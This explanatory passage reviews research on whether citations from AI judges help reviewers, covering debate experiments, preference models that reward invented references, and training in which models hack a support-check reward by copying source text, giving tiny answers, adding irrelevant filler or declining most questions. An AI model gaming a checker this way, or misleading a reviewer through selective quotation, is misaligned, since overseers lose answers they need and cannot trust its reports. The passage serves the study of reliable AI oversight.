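A reviewer who reads only the judge's quotations depends on what the judge chose to quote. Khan, Hughes and colleagues studied a more extreme version in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Readers had to choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they couldn't see, and AI advocates with the full story tried to persuade them.

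The advocates could quote from the story. A program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly, and the researchers told readers to trust only verified quotations. In one condition, a single advocate argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. In another, two advocates argued for opposite answers. Exchanges in both conditions lasted three rounds and had a 900-word limit.

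The table shows how often the readers chose correctly.

| What the readers saw | People | AI readers |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the two answers | 60% | 48% |
| Arguments and quotations from one advocate | 78% | 54% |
| Arguments and quotations from two opposed advocates | 88% | 76% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. People did much better with a single advocate than with none, even though that advocate defended the wrong answer half the time. But they still chose wrongly in 22% of cases. Adding an opponent cut errors by nearly half for both people and AI readers.

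The researchers read the transcripts of every case people got wrong. With one advocate, the most common problem was that the reader failed to get the key quotations from an advocate for the wrong answer. The advocate had no reason to volunteer them, and the reader couldn't look them up. With two advocates, the most common problem was that the one defending the right answer argued weakly, usually because it chose poor quotations.

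Making the advocates more persuasive also had opposite effects in the two conditions. Khan and colleagues generated several versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most convincing. This made AI readers less accurate with one advocate and more accurate with two. Taking a majority vote among several AI readers raised accuracy by 4 percentage points with two advocates but slightly lowered it with one, where extra votes couldn't supply a passage that none of the readers had seen.

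The quotations did less harm than the arguments around them. In a separate test with AI readers, accuracy was lowest when advocates could only argue, higher when they could argue and quote, and highest when they could only quote. Arguments gave the advocate for the wrong answer more opportunity to mislead. This suggests that a reviewer might judge better by reading the cited lines before the judge's explanation, though the researchers didn't run this test with people.

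Like the single advocate, an AI judge that quotes evidence for its verdict chooses which passages the reader sees. In the refund log, a judge that wrongly answers "met" can quote line 5, and a text search would find the quotation. A second model told to argue for "not met" could quote line 4, and the line numbers would show that the payment came first. But the comparison with the advocate exaggerates the danger, because a judge isn't told to defend a wrong answer, it is usually wrong much less than half the time, and its reviewer can normally open the log.

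The experiment used an earlier generation of models, with GPT-4 Turbo as both the strongest advocate and the strongest AI reader. The stories were about 7,000 tokens long, which any current model can easily read in full. Khan and colleagues report that Michael and colleagues had used the same kind of task earlier, in 2023, and found no benefit from debates between AI models.

### AI systems as readers of citations

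Other AI systems increasingly read these citations, and they can be too trusting. In the debate experiment, some AI readers ignored their instructions and believed quotations that the program had marked as unverified. Much newer judges in Shah and colleagues' study similarly accepted outdated citations because of a faulty record.

An evaluator that only counts references would reward models that invent them. Naboulsi tested this with a simple preference model, a program that predicts which of two answers an evaluator would choose. It used only surface features of the citations, such as their number, and had no information about whether the cited works existed. It chose answers from post-trained models 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. But post-training had also raised the rate of invented references from 4.8% to 56.7%.

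This preference model represents a careless evaluator and is far simpler than an AI judge. A language model might recognise a suspicious-looking reference, and one with web search could look it up. The result shows what happens if an evaluator rewards the number of citations without checking them, but it is unclear how strongly the best current judges do this.

Naboulsi considered whether models might learn to invent references during training because evaluators prefer answers that look well supported. The results are consistent with this, but models might also invent references because they have learned to follow instructions, including instructions to cite. Separating the two explanations would require training models with different rewards.

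### Learning to copy the source

Checking every citation doesn't remove the problem if developers then train a model to pass the check. Pham, Vu and colleagues (*Copying Is Not Grounding*, 2026) rewarded models for the share of their sentences that a small checking model classified as supported by the source passages. A model can earn this reward by reasoning more carefully about the passages, but copying them is easier.

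Let $s_a$ be the share of the model's own sentences that are supported, $s_c$ the share of copied sentences that are supported, and $\rho$ the share of sentences that are copied. The reward is then

$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

In one dataset with human labels, 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote themselves were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of the sentences they copied. The supported shares are therefore $s_a = 0.878$ for written sentences and $s_c = 0.981$ for copied ones. If a model increases the share of sentences it copies from 40% to 90%, its reward rises from 0.919 to 0.971, even though the sentences it writes itself are no more reliable.

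The researchers trained Qwen3.5 9B, a small openly available model, with this reward. They tested it on ASQA, a set of questions that each have several short reference answers. They also tried two common defences: penalties for drifting too far from the original model and for copying.

| Training | Reward (out of 100) | Words copied | Average length | Declined to answer | Reference answers included |
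|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 words | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward for supported sentences | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 words | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a penalty for drifting | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 words | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 words | 64.5% | 20.2% |

After training, the model's responses passed the check almost every time but contained far fewer of the right answers. They had shrunk to about 14 words, most of them copied. Each defence blocked one shortcut and encouraged another. When copying was penalised, the model declined nearly two-thirds of the questions, and many of its remaining sentences contained so little information that they needed no evidence, such as "The song was released."

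Filler can have the same effect as copying. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes a reward that counted supported claims and gave little weight to relevance. The score went up when the model added supported claims that had nothing to do with the question.

Pham and colleagues found a better reward, which gives credit only to sentences that the model wrote itself, that add something to the question, and that the passages support. It also compares individual sentences instead of whole answers, so an empty sentence gains nothing from appearing in a good answer. They tested four models on five sets of questions. In the median case, the new reward cut the error rate of the models' own sentences by 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%.

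The copying didn't mislead the two AI judges that compared whole answers. Neither preferred the answers from any of the standard training methods to those of the untrained model. The flaw was in rewarding a narrow property, sentence by sentence, when readers cared about the whole answer.

These experiments used rewards from a checker to train models that wrote answers rather than verdicts. But developers would create a similar incentive if they trained a judge by rewarding it for every citation that passed a support check. The judge could score well by quoting long stretches of the log and claiming only what those lines plainly state, even if its verdicts stayed the same or got worse.

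One possible remedy is to reward support and correctness together. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes a medical system whose training reward does this. Leaving out two smaller terms, the reward is

$$R = r_{\text{acc}} \times \mathbf{1}[r_{\text{faith}} > 0] + \lambda\, r_{\text{faith}}$$

Here $r_{\text{acc}}$ is the reward for a correct answer, and $r_{\text{faith}}$ measures how well the cited evidence supports the claims. If any claim falls below a set level of support, $r_{\text{faith}}$ becomes negative and the model loses the whole reward for a correct answer. The last term still gives some reward for a wrong answer with well-supported claims, so $\lambda$ has to be small enough that being right matters more.

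### When a citation is a safeguard

A citation protects against mistakes only if someone looks at it. Suppose reviewers looked up citations for 9.8% of verdicts, the same rate as Ding and colleagues' participants, and caught 80% of the mistakes when they looked. They would correct fewer than 8% of the wrong verdicts, raising a judge's accuracy from 90% to about 90.8%. Professional reviewers would probably look more often. Software can also make looking almost effortless by printing the cited lines and a few lines of context next to the verdict, instead of a number or a link.

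The cited lines must also be enough to show whether the verdict is right. When a criterion concerns one explicit statement, a reviewer can often confirm a "met" verdict in seconds. When the verdict depends on the order of events, on something missing from the log or on the tone of the whole log, the reviewer needs more than the passage the judge picked. A second model that searches for evidence against the verdict could supply some of what the judge left out, as the opposing advocate did in the debates.

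A citation that nobody checks is at most a sign of the verdict's quality. It can be a useful sign if wrong verdicts are harder to support than right ones, but training a judge to produce good-looking citations would make it less reliable.

Developers can find out which of these situations they are in by mixing known wrong verdicts into the reviewers' ordinary work. One group of reviewers would see only the verdict and the log, a second would also see the cited lines, and a third would see the cited lines and record their own answers before seeing the verdict. Counting the wrong verdicts each group corrected and the right ones it overturned would give $d$ and $f$ directly. If the second group approved more of the wrong verdicts than the first, the citations would be making them harder to notice.
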